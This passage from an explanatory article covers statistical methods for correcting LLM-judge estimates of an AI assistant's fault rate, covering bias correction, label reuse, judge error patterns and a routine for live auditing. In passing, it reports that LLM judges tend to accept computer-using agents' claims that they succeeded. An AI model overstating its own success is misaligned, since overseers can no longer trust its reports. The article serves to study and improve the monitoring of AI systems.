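estimate = judge's rate on all steps − (judge's rate on labelled steps − experts' rate on labelled steps).

In the sample, the judge flagged 90 steps and the experts flagged 69, so the judge's rate was 7 points too high. Subtracting 7 points from the live rate of 30% gives 23%. This method doesn't divide by a quantity that shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge harms the estimate less.

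Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance as

*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + [(1 − *θ*)(1 − specificity) + *θ*(1 − sensitivity) − (*θ* − *p*)²] / *m*,

where *θ* is the true fault rate, *p* the flagged rate, *n* the number of judged steps and *m* the number of human labels. The second term is usually much larger, because *m* is small and the judge's errors drive that term. A tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, chosen to make the variance as small as possible, so that a weak judge counts for less.

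The table shows the standard error for 300 human labels, 20,000 judged steps and a true rate of 23%. The figure in brackets is roughly how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Judge that catches 80% and clears 85% | Judge right 95% of the time on both kinds of step |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.024 (300) | 0.024 (300) |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.033 (160) | 0.014 (850) |
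| Prediction-powered inference | 0.023 (330) | 0.013 (1,020) |
| Tuned version | 0.020 (460) | 0.012 (1,150) |

A mediocre judge saves few human labels. With the untuned method, its 20,000 verdicts are worth about 30 more human labels, while the better judge's are worth about 720. Improving the judge may therefore be a better use of money than judging more steps. Tuning the method costs nothing and helps the weaker judge most.

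### Reusing old labels

A developer may want to save money by reusing last month's labels for this month's steps. Whether that is safe depends on what has changed since then.

If only the share of faulty steps has changed, Rogan–Gladen still works, as Lee and colleagues point out, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common faults are. Prediction-powered inference can give the wrong estimate in that case. Suppose experts labelled a sample in a month when 10% of steps were faulty and the judge flagged 21.5%, which is 11.5 points too many. If the fault rate then rises to 23% and the judge flags 30%, subtracting the old 11.5 points gives an estimate of 18.5%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 23%.

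If a component has changed, neither method is safe with old labels, because a judge can be better at grading one model's answers than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two older open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much better at grading Qwen. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

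The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind when it was actually ahead. Correcting them with Rogan–Gladen, using one set of error rates for both models, widened the deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference. Tuned prediction-powered inference, using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Similarly, if the developer of the research assistant installs a better page reader but corrects the judge's verdicts with the old reader's labels, the upgrade could look like a step backwards. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when these differ between models.

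### Choosing which items to label

These corrections need a random sample. Unell and colleagues' Metric Match, which chooses among random samples with the help of other LLMs, is instead used to estimate a coefficient, such as the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'.

The method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with random selection across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement. When Unell and colleagues averaged the errors in each setting, the method had a lower error than random selection in 83.8% of comparisons. It beat random selection in only 65.2% of comparisons on the decision a developer usually faces, which is whether a judge's agreement with people is above a required threshold. The method favours sets that look typical to LLMs, so the chosen set is unsuitable for estimating how often the assistant fails.

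### How often a judge's flags hold up

A correction can fix the estimate of the overall fault rate, but it doesn't show which flags are right, and the assistant acts on individual flags. Pisupati and colleagues studied this in their dataset Counsel. Their judges, open-weight LLMs, were given only the steps up to the one they were judging, as they would be at run time. Data scientists then reviewed 1,131 of the errors the judges had flagged, with access to the whole run.

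Of the flags, 555 (49%) were right about both the location of the error and the explanation. Another 289 (26%) marked a real error but explained it badly, and 287 (25%) should not have been raised. A wrong explanation matters if the assistant passes it to the page reader with an instruction to try again.

The judge was more accurate when it reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the share of flags that were false alarms fell from 41% with little reasoning to 16% with a lot, and the judge also found more real errors. The annotators could see each judge's explanation during their review, so these figures may somewhat overstate the judges' accuracy.

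Some errors recur across LLM judges. They tend to accept an agent's claim that it succeeded, as Sun and colleagues found with computer-using agents. They can also grade harshly. On six of the seven collections with graded scales that Rao and Callison-Burch used, Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower average marks than people did. Using a vendor's more expensive model didn't solve the problem, because those models repeated the errors Jev had made most confidently.

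Judges also miss faults that can be seen only by comparing steps. The coffee agent's judge could catch faults visible in a single message, such as an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language. It did badly when it had to match "confirm my order" to an order from three messages earlier.

Recent evidence for two other well-known biases is weaker. Researchers have often reported that LLMs favour text from their own family of models, but Pisupati and colleagues found no significant effect in their judges. In the study of recommended items, the judge's net error was almost the same on its own vendor's output (−0.041) as on other vendors' output (−0.039). The scores from Narayanan's judge varied with the length of the summary, but removing the effect of length changed the results only slightly. The system that wrote the summary explained 39.5% of the variation in scores before the adjustment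 and 36.9% after it.

### Error that more data does not remove

Judging more steps narrows the confidence interval, but the interval can still be centered on the wrong number. With 20,000 judged steps, the uncorrected estimate of the assistant's fault rate is 30%, plus or minus 0.6 points, but the true rate is 23%.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured where this kind of error comes from. Three LLM judges each classified 141 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperature settings. The 50,760 calls cost about $12. Disagreement between judges over particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the variation, while prompt wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%. A developer with one judge might therefore gain more from adding another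 than from rewriting the prompt. The prompts differed only modestly, so the experiment may understate the effect of wording.

Confidence intervals that ignored these sources of variation were too narrow. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 80% of the time on the safety data and 49% of the time on ratings of political ideology.

Messing also compared LLM verdicts with those of nine people, who had judged whether 50 chatbot answers about state institutions favoured one country over another. A single LLM judge matched the human majority on 76.3% of answers on average, ranging from 66% to 84% depending on the model, prompt and temperature. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80%. The LLM verdicts tended to be less accurate on answers where they varied more (correlation −0.68), so a developer can use this variation to decide which steps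 people should review.

Human labels correct much of the judge's bias in the fault rate, because prediction-powered inference uses them to estimate the judge's average error and subtract it, whatever its source. A poorly chosen judge then widens the confidence interval but doesn't shift its centre.

### A routine for live use

After the first 300 labels, the experts can label 50 random steps a week, still without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge agrees with them on 84% of steps, it will disagree on about 8 of the 50 in a normal week. The developer can investigate when there are 14 or more disagreements, which would happen by chance only once or twice a year. Fifty labels are too few to detect a small change, but four weeks of labels combined are enough to detect a change of about six points or more in the fault rate.

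Meanwhile, the people on duty can decide the doubtful cases. Messing's results support running several cheap judges on each step and referring the steps they disagree on to a person. But the judges in that study disagreed on about 6% of responses. The same share of the assistant's steps would be 12,000 a day, about four times the 2,880 questions that two people can answer. The developer therefore has to rank the doubtful steps by how much harm a mistake would do, so that people check a doubtful email to the town council before a doubtful search query.

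Sending doubtful cases to a stronger LLM instead of a person gains little accuracy, because LLM judges make many of the same mistakes. The developer needs to keep the labels on referred cases separate from the weekly audit, because those cases come from unusually hard steps and would make the judge look worse than it is. Only the audit lets people find errors that all the judges make confidently.

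Between audits, the flagged rate is the quickest sign of drift. At 200,000 steps a day, chance moves the daily rate by about 0.1 percentage points, so a rise from 30% to 33% is real. It could mean that the share of faulty steps has risen from 23% to about 28%, or that the judge's specificity has fallen from 85% to about 81%. Other warning signs are a rise in low-confidence verdicts, more disagreement between judges and fewer retries that succeed.

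To find out whether the judge has changed, the developer can run it every day on the 300 steps the experts have already labelled. If its verdicts on those steps change more than they usually do between runs, the vendor has probably updated the model. If they don't, the live steps have changed, and the experts need to label a fresh sample to show whether the assistant is making more mistakes or the judge is misreading a new kind of page.
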